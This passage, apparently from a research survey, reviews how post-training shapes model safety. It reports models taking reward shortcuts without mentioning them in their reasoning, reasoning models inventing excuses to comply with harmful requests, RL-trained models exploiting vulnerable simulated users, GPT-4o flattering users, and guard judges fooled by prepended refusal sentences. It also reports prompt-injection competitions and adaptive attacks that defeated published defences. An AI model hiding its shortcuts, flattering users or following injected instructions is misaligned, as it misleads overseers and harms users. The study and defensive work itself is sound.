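OpenAI reports that the method improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, made the remaining failures less severe and substantially increased helpfulness. Comparing GPT-5, which had this training, with the earlier o3 can't isolate the training's effect, because the models differ in other ways. But OpenAI found the same pattern in controlled experiments, which makes the change in reward a plausible cause. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in post-training research towards explanations and safe alternatives,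 although its own method changes how the model declines without changing which requests it declines.

### Reasoning training and lost instructions

A reward that omits instruction-following can also weaken it. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark that tests whether models follow a user's constraints while solving mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning often made models worse at following these constraints, as did longer chains of reasoning.

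A reward that checks only the final answer could have this effect even if it is always accurate. Suppose a model keeps to a required format in half its responses, and 40% of those are correct, compared with 60% of the responses that ignore the format. Strong optimisation for correctness leaves only the correct responses, in their original proportions, so compliance falls from 50% to 40%. The reasoning itself is another possible cause, as *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning can draw attention away from the instruction tokens.

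If the reward is the problem, adding the missing check should help. *VerIF* (2025) added it by rewarding models for following instructions. The training data contained only single-turn instructions in English, but the trained model also improved on multi-turn conversations, other languages and system prompts, without getting worse at mathematical reasoning. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to weaken instruction-following. Reasoning can even improve it, as when GPT-5.4 handled ranked instructions far better at a high reasoning setting.

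Separate scores for correctness and compliance don't show how often a model achieves both in the same response. A model that scores 80% on each might achieve both in only 60% of its responses. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* therefore examines whether training preserves the two together.

Training may also teach a model to look for what earns a reward instead of what the user asked for. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model increasingly favoured hints about the reward over direct instructions during reinforcement learning focused on capabilities. This is only one artificial setting, but it directly shows the conflict between seeking reward and following instructions.

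### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports an accidental finding from a Google training run. A penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended, also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

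*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during training, so the model had not simply stopped taking shortcuts. If shortcuts themselves increased by the same amount, the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less, although it comes from only two runs.

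This failure came from a training penalty on describing the behaviour, not from raters' preferences. One way to avoid the penalty was to leave out the description. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Sun and colleagues' safety training does score reasoning for harmful content, so it could have a similar side effect, with the model leaving dangerous considerations out of its reasoning while still acting on them.

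## Experiments that repeat or vary the training run

Google's finding about penalised reasoning is based on two training runs, and two runs can differ by chance. To tell whether a particular change caused a difference, researchers have to train the same kind of model many times and vary one thing at a time. This is expensive, so most of the models in these experiments are small.

### A second run on the same data

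In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang and colleagues asked whether pretraining again on the same data would produce a model with the same weak points. They started with 75 base models of one billion parameters from a public collection, three for each of 25 data recipes. A recipe is a body of text plus the way its makers filtered and mixed it. The three models for each recipe were pretrained with different seeds, which are numbers that fix the network's random starting weights and the order of the data.

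The team gave every base model the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, including the same safety data. They did this twice per base model, with two post-training seeds that changed only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models, and each answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. If $a_p$ and $b_p$ are the shares of replies to prompt $p$ in which models A and B didn't refuse, the correlation between the models is

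$$r_{AB}=\frac{\sum_p (a_p-\bar a)(b_p-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_p (a_p-\bar a)^2\,\sum_p (b_p-\bar b)^2}},$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages over all prompts. A value of 1 means that the two sets of rates rise and fall together perfectly. Twenty replies give only a rough estimate of each rate, so the team also corrected the correlations for sampling noise. The last column of the table takes the prompts that got past one model at least 90% of the time, and gives the share that did the same to the other model.

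| What the two models have in common | Correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Switching to a new run on the same data lowered the correlation far more than the additional switch to new data did, and the order was the same in all 25 recipes. But a correlation of 0.779 is still high. Nearly all the models refuse the bluntest requests and give in to the strongest jailbreaks, so any two agree to some extent. On the 10% of prompts that worked best against one model, a model from another run on the same data failed only about 7% less often. All these models share most of their weak points, and the pretraining run accounts for much of the rest.

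The seed itself mattered little. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, the three models had an average correlation of only 0.844 with one another. Runs with the same seed can differ because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. In a separate test, the weights of two such runs differed by a few parts in a million after one step. By the end of a full run, the distance between a rerun and the original was 94% of the distance between runs with different seeds. Some of a model's weak points therefore come from accidents of pretraining that are hard to reproduce.

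### Which prompts fail and how often

The data recipe seems to matter much more for how often a model fails. Chang and colleagues averaged each model's failure rate over all the jailbreak prompts and split the variance of these averages by source. The data recipe explained 49%, the pretraining run within a recipe 32%, and the post-training seed 19%. These estimates are very uncertain (the range for the data recipe is 12% to 70%), so the ranking may not hold.

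This doesn't conflict with the correlations, because a correlation doesn't depend on the average failure rate. Suppose model A fails on three prompts 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, and model B fails on them 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. Their correlation is 1, though B's failure rate is 20 percentage points higher on every prompt. A third model with rates of 60%, 40% and 20% has the same average as A but a correlation with it of −1. Data can therefore make a model weaker overall without changing which prompts are hardest for it, and a new training run can change which prompts are hardest without changing the average.

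The post-training seed changed only the order of the examples, so the 0.984 figure does not show that post-training hardly matters. Changing the examples themselves can have a large effect, as it did in Qi and colleagues' recovery training. Chang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with different safety data and found almost the same gap between pairs of models from one run and pairs from two. But both models in each pair were trained on the same safety data, so this result shows that the gap persists, not that the choice of safety data is unimportant.

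The automated judge also missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 52.8%, which an audit lowered to 27.8%. Hand labels for four models still showed a gap, but it was 0.156 rather than the 0.203 the judge found on the same replies. The gap also appeared in models of 150 and 300 million parameters. Nobody has repeated the experiment on models close to the size of those companies deploy.

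### The last text before post-training

Pretraining can also leave a difference that only shows up later. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model and finished pretraining each on a different set of 500 million tokens, about 1% of its pretraining. One copy got ordinary web text, while another got safety text consisting of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. All six then had identical supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse.

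After supervised fine-tuning, the web and safety copies scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction-following and general ability, so a developer testing them at that stage would have had no reason to prefer either. Direct preference optimisation for helpfulness then lowered refusal of harmful requests by 32.2 points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task widened the difference, lowering refusal by 16.9 and 6.1 points respectively, even though both copies learned the arithmetic equally well.

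Most of the protection disappeared when another 500 million tokens of web text followed the safety text. The effect also shrank as the safety text became a smaller part of pretraining, from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens to about 0.5 after 4 trillion. Large models train on trillions of tokens, so a developer would probably need far more safety text to see any benefit, which Lu and colleagues didn't test. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' output was, so the surviving effect was a general readiness to refuse rather than better judgment about harm.

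### Changing the method of post-training

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) varied the training method instead. They trained three base models to refuse, using three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on answers preceded by reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation that raises the odds of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one without a reference model. The table gives the attack success rate on 2,000 jailbreak prompts, followed by the over-refusal rate on 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming.

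| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| Preference optimisation | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Plain supervised fine-tuning did badly on both measures, so a model can become much more reluctant to answer harmless questions without becoming much safer. Preference optimisation stopped the most attacks on every model, but it still made each one refuse about a third of the harmless prompts.

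The training method also changed how the models compute refusal. In all three models, the refusal directions from supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama, one attention head had the largest effect on refusal after supervised fine-tuning. After training with reasoning, a feed-forward layer had the largest effect, and preference optimisation spread the effect over several feed-forward layers.

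Nguyen and colleagues present this as a comparison in which only the training objective varies, but the training data varied too, so some of the differences could come from the data. They built a different dataset of 11,179 prompts for preference optimisation, which needs pairs of answers, and the reasoning was extra text written by GPT-4o. They also trained at only one size and didn't repeat the training with other seeds to see how much the internal measurements vary by chance.

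They conclude that no training method has all three properties they want: refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, steering towards safety that preserves general ability, and behaviour that small local edits can correct. This conclusion rests on nine models, so I wouldn't assume it holds for others. The second property seems to depend more on the model than on the training method. Strong steering destroyed Llama's accuracy on a knowledge test after all three kinds of training, while Gemma's accuracy stayed stable in every case. They also count longer replies as a drawback of training with reasoning, though reply length isn't one of their three properties.

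### Refusal lost through harmless fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune an aligned model for their own purposes, and this can undo some of its refusal training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2024 that this happens even when the new data is harmless. They suggested forgetting as a possible cause but didn't test that explanation.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. In one example, the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank. A version trained for 200 steps on 1,600 everyday instructions and answers began to give a plan, while a version given the same amount of training on school mathematics problems still refused.

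Of the 138 versions, 84 answered at least 10 percentage points more harmful requests than the original model. General instruction data usually had this effect and data for a single task usually didn't, but this pattern isn't reliable. Mathematics problems weakened refusal in OLMo 2 13B by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same set of problems also did substantial damage in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model that kept refusing in the bank example. Runs with the same model and data but different random seeds differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

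Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained linear probes to separate the two in each original model, then applied the probes unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the reply, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions where refusal had weakened, compared with 87% in versions where it hadn't. Versions with a smaller remaining gap answered more harmful requests.

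This fits Zhao and colleagues' account of separate signals for harm and refusal, and makes simple forgetting an unlikely explanation. It doesn't prove that the shrinking gap causes the failures, because the team measured hidden states without changing them. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different datasets, so the probes may partly detect style. The probes showed the same contrast on requests from new sources, but they were weaker there to begin with.

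### Reasoning training that produces excuses

Training a model to reason about mathematics or code can do more damage. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) compared open reasoning models with the aligned models they were built from. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, while the reasoning models did so for 60% to 95%. The scoring counted any answer above the safest levels of a five-point scale as harmful, but the increase is too large for such strict scoring to explain.

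In roughly 20–60% of the successful attacks, the model wrote an excuse for complying. For example, when asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. In more than 85% of the replies with an excuse, the model also wrote that the request was harmful or illegal. Yong and Bach searched the training data of one of the models, s1.1, for its common excuses and found none of them, so the model hadn't simply copied them.

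They also tested whether the excuses affect the outcome by pushing s1.1's hidden states towards "harmful" just after an excuse, and the model refused more often. Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to its roughly 1,000 training examples brought refusals above 95% without hurting its reasoning. The retrained model still made excuses in about 37% of its safe replies, but then refused. As with recovery training, adding a small amount of missing data fixed most of the problem, which suggests a gap in post-training rather than a limit of the network.

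Reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't guarantee safety, though it may do less harm than fine-tuning in some settings. There is a reasonable argument that it should be safer than fine-tuning. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, a prompt on which every response earns the same reward keeps its original distribution of responses, so rewarding correct arithmetic should leave refusals alone. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) concludes that such training can improve reasoning without weakening safety, under assumptions it calls plausible. But a real network uses the same weights for arithmetic and refusal. Reinforcement learning was the only reasoning training for two of the model families that Yong and Bach found making excuses, and both of Lu and colleagues' copies lost refusals while learning arithmetic.

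### Why refusal rebounds

Researchers proposed several theories in 2026 for why harmless training undoes refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) locates the damage in the late layers that turn recognizing harm into refusing. Swapping hidden states between models showed that these layers control whether a model refuses or complies. Cao and colleagues agree that the models still recognize harm, but in five of their eight models the change was already visible halfway through the network. The two results are compatible if the change starts in the middle layers and takes effect in the late ones.

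*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues mathematically that early updates may avoid the parameters that matter for safety, but the curvature of the new task's loss gradually steers training towards them. Under the paper's conditions, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the damage by 16. One eighth of the way through training, this law predicts about 0.02% of the final damage, but Cao and colleagues found that harmful compliance had already risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. Compliance isn't the same quantity as the loss in the theorem, and the law may hold only very early in training, but it doesn't describe how these models lost their refusals.

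Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the rebound by what fine-tuning does to the replies a model already favours. Training on new text raises the probability of that text and lowers the probability of whatever the model would have written instead. Take the simplest case, a one-token reply, and suppose that safe and unsafe replies never use the same token. Let $s$ be the probability of a safe reply, $a_i$ and $b_i$ the probabilities of token $i$ among safe and unsafe replies, and $p_i$ its probability in the new data. If training on one prompt carries over fully to another, each step changes $s$ in proportion to

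$$s(1-s)\Big[\underbrace{-s\sum_i a_i^2+(1-s)\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{rebound}}+\underbrace{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)\,p_i}_{\text{drive}}\Big].$$

The drive depends on the new data and is zero if that data contains none of these tokens, while the rebound depends only on the model. Suppose 90% of replies are safe and the unsafe ones are spread evenly over ten tokens. If every safe reply uses the same token, the rebound is $-0.9+0.01=-0.89$. If the safe replies are also spread evenly over ten tokens, it is only $-0.09+0.01=-0.08$. A model that always refuses in the same words should therefore lose its refusals much faster than one that varies its wording.

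Experiments by Huang and colleagues are consistent with the theory. They trained models on refusals ranging from one fixed template to many styles, then fine-tuned them on either unsafe answers or harmless instructions. Among models that started out equally safe, those trained on less varied refusals lost their safety faster. This might be a problem for models with stock refusal openings, such as Llama 2 Chat, but nobody has tested the theory on that model.

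Ji and colleagues proposed earlier that fine-tuned models revert towards their pretrained behaviour. Huang and colleagues found that the rebound also works in the other direction, since models trained to misbehave improved quickly when trained on harmless data. They also found that models that had lost their safe behaviour relearned it faster if their original safety training had been longer, even when the models being compared started from about the same safety rate. The team couldn't measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so the results support the theory's predictions but not each term of the formula. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data.

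### Safety training as a buffer

Safety training can sometimes keep a model from behaving badly even when later training rewards it for doing so. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to please simulated users. Half of these users responded well to harmful replies, such as encouragement to take drugs, but a model could also please them safely, for example by asking questions.

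When Eshuijs and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning in a setting where the model acted as a therapist, most of the larger models learned little harmful behaviour. To test whether size or training protected them, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter base models in the same way. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models the same size as the base models showed little or no harm, so size alone doesn't explain the protection. The researchers credit safety training, which is likely, though chat models also differ from base models in the rest of their post-training.

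The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward replies the model writes. In these experiments, each model wrote about 1,500 replies to the susceptible users. A model that gives a harmful reply one time in a thousand would produce one or two, too few to learn much from, while a model that does so a fifth of the time would produce 300. Recovery from a harmful opening is hard to learn for the same reason. The researchers suggest that training on replies from another source would bypass the buffer, but they didn't run that comparison.

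The buffer is also hard to detect before training and depends on the situation. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters showed no sign of exploiting susceptible users before training, yet afterward the 4-billion-parameter model was more harmful than the two smaller Qwen models. When the model was a general assistant and had to infer from a user's writing style that they wanted approval, larger models became more harmful. That pattern disappeared when the researchers told the model it was a therapist, and nearly reversed when they also stated the user's vulnerability openly and removed the cues in the writing style.

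## Red-teaming and what searching for failures shows

Retraining experiments mostly measure failures that somebody has already found. Red-teamers find failures by trying to make a model misbehave before a real attacker does. One successful attempt proves that a failure is possible. It's much harder to infer from such attempts how often the failure will happen, and harder still to trace it to the architecture, training or deployment.

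### How a red-team exercise works

A red team starts with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can see and change. It then picks a target behaviour that someone can check, such as an agent sending a particular file to an outside address. To find inputs that cause this behaviour, people try an idea, read the model's reply and revise. Some automated methods keep a pool of promising attempts and use a language model to vary them, while others use reinforcement learning to train a model that writes attacks. The team then scores the attempts, groups the successful ones by how they work, and reruns them to see whether they still succeed.

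*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. Each of the competition's 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking email, and let the attacker write one part of what the agent would read. To win, the attacker usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model scored the reply.

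The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. But they had only one turn to succeed, and an attempt counted as a success only if the participant submitted it for judging.

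When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, many failed even against the model they had originally worked on. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Models sample their words with some randomness, so some recorded successes reflect reliable weaknesses while others are partly luck.

Fixed sets of attacks also go out of date as models improve, so Gray Swan has repeated the competition. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

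### Defences against testers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, instead attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

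Two of the defences only changed the prompt, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Against these, fixed attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, had success rates as low as 1%, but attacks found by automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters that screen text for attacks let through more than 90% of them, and the fourth let through 71%.

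Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 people together beat every challenge. On a subset of the challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans collectively succeeded 100% of the time, with a challenge counted as beaten if any one person beat it.

This is convincing evidence that the defences can fail, but not that they are useless. The researchers deliberately ignored the resources an attack needs. In the contest, a defence called MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. Someone still got past MELON, but an attacker with limited tries would have had a much harder time.

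Those percentages are also not very reliable. Adding a filter called PromptGuard apparently raised the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 9.3% to 23.8%. It's hard to see how blocking some attacks could make the others more effective. More likely, different people attacked the two versions, or the same people had learned more by the time they reached the second.

### How often a model fails

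If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=0.01$ and $n=250$, this gives $1-0.99^{250}\approx0.92$. Under this formula, an attacker who can keep trying will probably get through even at a 1% failure rate.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because they share a model, a scenario and often an idea. Suppose the model fails on 2% of attempts in half of the scenarios and never fails in the other half. The average failure rate is still 1%, but after 250 attempts at each scenario the attacker will have succeeded in only about 50% of them, not the 92% expected if every attempt had an independent 1% chance. If instead the model always fails in one scenario in a hundred and never in the rest, the attacker succeeds in 1% of scenarios however many attempts they make. Learning has the opposite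 effect, since a person who studies each failed attempt may do better on the next.

Published success rates for repeated attempts rise more slowly than the formula for independent attempts predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's finding that one set of strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have reached about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Independent attempts would have passed 99% by the 24th. Some scenarios evidently take many more attempts to break than others.

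One model can therefore have many correct failure rates. The table lists the rates for Claude Opus 4.5 from Gray Swan's benchmark and from the competition.

| What the percentage measures | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts in the competition | 0.5% |
| Successful reruns of attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| Success with one attempt on the benchmark | 4.7% |
| Success within ten attempts on the benchmark | 33.6% |
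| Competition scenarios in which anyone succeeded | 35.1% |
| Success within 100 attempts on the benchmark | 63.0% |

The rate a company should expect in use depends on how many attackers it has and how hard they try, so none of these rates predicts it.

Newer models do better on similar tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers' success rate within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3% in scenarios of the same kind, and it sets no limit on the rate for attacks unlike those tested.

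The same caution applies when a search for jailbreaks finds none. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. It also reported that the related Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, so progress isn't uniform.

### Harm that a refusal can hide

Testing only one reply per prompt can miss harmful replies that the model has a substantial chance of giving. Suppose a model's first word begins a refusal with probability 0.6 and an answer with probability 0.4, and half of the answers are harmful. If the tester always takes the most likely word, the test records a refusal, even though a reply sampled from the model would be harmful with probability 0.2.

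Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measure this probability directly. For a prompt $x$ and continuations of $L$ tokens, they define harmful reachability as

$$H_L(x)=\sum_{y_{1:L}\ \text{judged harmful}}p(y_{1:L}\mid x).$$

There are too many possible continuations to add up, so the method follows no more than the two most likely tokens at each of eight steps. This gives up to 256 continuations, which another model judges. Because the method drops all the other branches, it can underestimate the total, so a low value doesn't prove that a model is safe.

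Four open models refused all 100 harmful requests in the standard test, which chooses the most likely word at each step. But average reachability was 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.004 for two Qwen 2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral 7B, so Mistral's refusals were far less secure than the others'.

The usual test looks especially bad here because it used only the most likely reply. For a request with a reachability of 0.211, a tester who sampled ten replies would have about a 91% chance of seeing a harmful one. The method is more useful for finding much rarer failures or deciding where to search. When the team sampled 100 replies to each of 540 prompts, prompts with higher reachability generally produced more harmful replies. Choosing the jailbreak template with the highest reachability for each request made the jailbreak 2.6 to 7.4 times as likely to succeed as choosing a template at random.

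After only eight tokens, however, the judge mostly measures whether the model has started to comply. This fits the evidence for shallow alignment but misses cases where the model starts to answer and then stops. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which many providers of closed models don't reveal in full.

The ranking of the models also depended on the attack. Mistral was the weakest of the four without an attack but did better than the two Qwen models with one. Across 18 jailbreak templates, the highest reachability averaged 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for the Qwen models. Kapoor and colleagues also cite work by Chouldechova and colleagues showing that success rates from different papers aren't comparable if the threat models, judges or numbers of attempts differ.

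### Mistakes in scoring

Every count of failures depends on a judge, and a red team that scores thousands of responses usually needs an automated one. Many teams use guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognise harmful text. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, added a refusal sentence to the beginning of otherwise unchanged harmful responses. At least one of three such sentences changed the verdict of WildGuard, a guard model, from harmful to harmless on 37.7% of the responses. Neutral sentences did so on 0.7%. WildGuard had recognised only 67.4% of the original responses as harmful, so the refusal sentences made it miss more than half of those it had recognised.

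The guard's training data probably explains this. It contained 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, none of them labeled "harmful", so a classifier could learn that refusal language means safety. Two guard models trained on a wider range of safe responses were fooled much less often, at rates of 5.6% and 4.9%, close to their rates for neutral sentences.

Judges also make the opposite mistake and count harmless replies as successes. A reply can agree to help but provide nothing useful, and a judge that only checks for refusal phrases will call that a jailbreak. Lyu and colleagues' test of harmful text inside refusals had this weakness. An automated attacker can learn to exploit such errors. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker found that repeating a phrase many times made the model likely to echo it, which earned a high score but revealed nothing about the defence. The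 researchers checked their reported attacks by hand for this reason.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful goals, had three models vote on every apparent success. If each judge is wrong 10% of the time independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but if all three have learned the same shortcut, the majority is wrong as often as one judge. Rechecking apparent successes also can't recover real successes that the first judge missed.

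People can disagree about whether a jailbreak succeeded. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

### Many attacks, few strategies

A large collection of attacks may repeat the same trick many times. In Gray Swan's competition, one template with minor changes in wording accounted for 63 successful attacks, which covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. For each of the four most widely applicable templates, a single participant supplied every attack. The number of successes against two of the models rose sharply around the time that people discovered such templates, so those models' failure rates depended partly on when the discoveries happened.

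Automated attackers are more prone to repeat themselves because they are rewarded for each success, and the easiest way to get more reward is to reuse a strategy that works. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that most earlier tools for finding prompt injections were designed for high success rates with few queries, not for variety. Google's red-teaming of Gemini 4 does reward new techniques, but Google hasn't published how many strategies it covers.

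*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more successful attacker provides better training data for a defence. Against Qwen3 4B, the attack tool PISmith found 7,132 successful injections and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The team used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the model, each to resist one tool's injections. They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. The strongest attack succeeded on 47.5% of the tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, compared with 27.5% against the other copy.

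That is 19 tasks against 11, and the gap could be partly due to chance. The team made three more comparisons, using another model or another training method. The larger collection did worse in two and better in one, each time by one or two tasks. The results give good reason to doubt that a bigger collection guarantees a better defence, but they don't establish that PISmith's attacks make worse training data.

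To look for repetition, He and colleagues had a language model describe the strategy behind each attack, then scored each collection from 0 to 1 on how well its strategies explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3 4B levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's also stopped improving early. An attacker the team rewarded for finding new strategies reached about 0.60. Both older tools already had rewards or settings meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, which an attacker can produce without changing its strategy.

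### From a discovered failure to a cause

An attack that works on many models suggests that they share a weakness. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on every other model. Their paper attributes such shared weaknesses to instruction-following architectures in one place and to instruction-following training in another. The competition can't show which explanation is right, because the models presumably have similar architectures, pretraining text and post-training. Participants also reused attacks that had worked elsewhere, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

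Differences between models are a little more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 17 times as often as Claude Opus 4.5, and a design they share can't explain that gap. Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's family and training predicted its resistance to attacks better than its general ability did. But developers change many things at once, and chance differences between pretraining runs also affect which attacks work.

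Testing one model in two settings can show how deployment affects failures. Attackers given 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface 78.6% of the time, but all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. Extra safeguards lowered the graphical interface figure to 57.1%. Anthropic also added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocks one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Such a classifier can stop the failure without changing what the underlying model would have done.

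Red-teaming can reveal more about training when researchers attack a model, retrain it and attack it again. He et al. trained models on their more varied attacks with a method that also rewards finishing the user's task. Adaptive attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded only 0–10% of the time across three models, while performance on ordinary tasks changed little. This suggests that developers can prevent many of these failures during post-training. Measuring ordinary performance was essential because a model can also resist attacks by becoming less capable. In the team's earlier comparison, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded less often after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning also cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 40% to about 16%.

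## Failures observed in deployed systems

He and colleagues controlled the training, so they could attack a model, retrain it and attack it again. When a commercial product fails, outsiders usually have only the provider's explanation and whatever they can reproduce themselves. The provider chooses what to disclose and may have changed several things at once, and there is rarely a comparable group of users who got only one change. Some diagnoses of product failures are still much better supported than others.

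### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. Late that Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

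OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later it explained in more detail that the GPT-4o update had combined several changes, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

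That would explain why each change looked good when OpenAI tested it alone. Suppose the main reward scores an honest correction 1 point above flattery, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.4 points towards flattery. The correction still scores 0.6 points higher with any one change and 0.2 points higher with any two. With all three, flattery scores 0.2 points higher, so training favours it.

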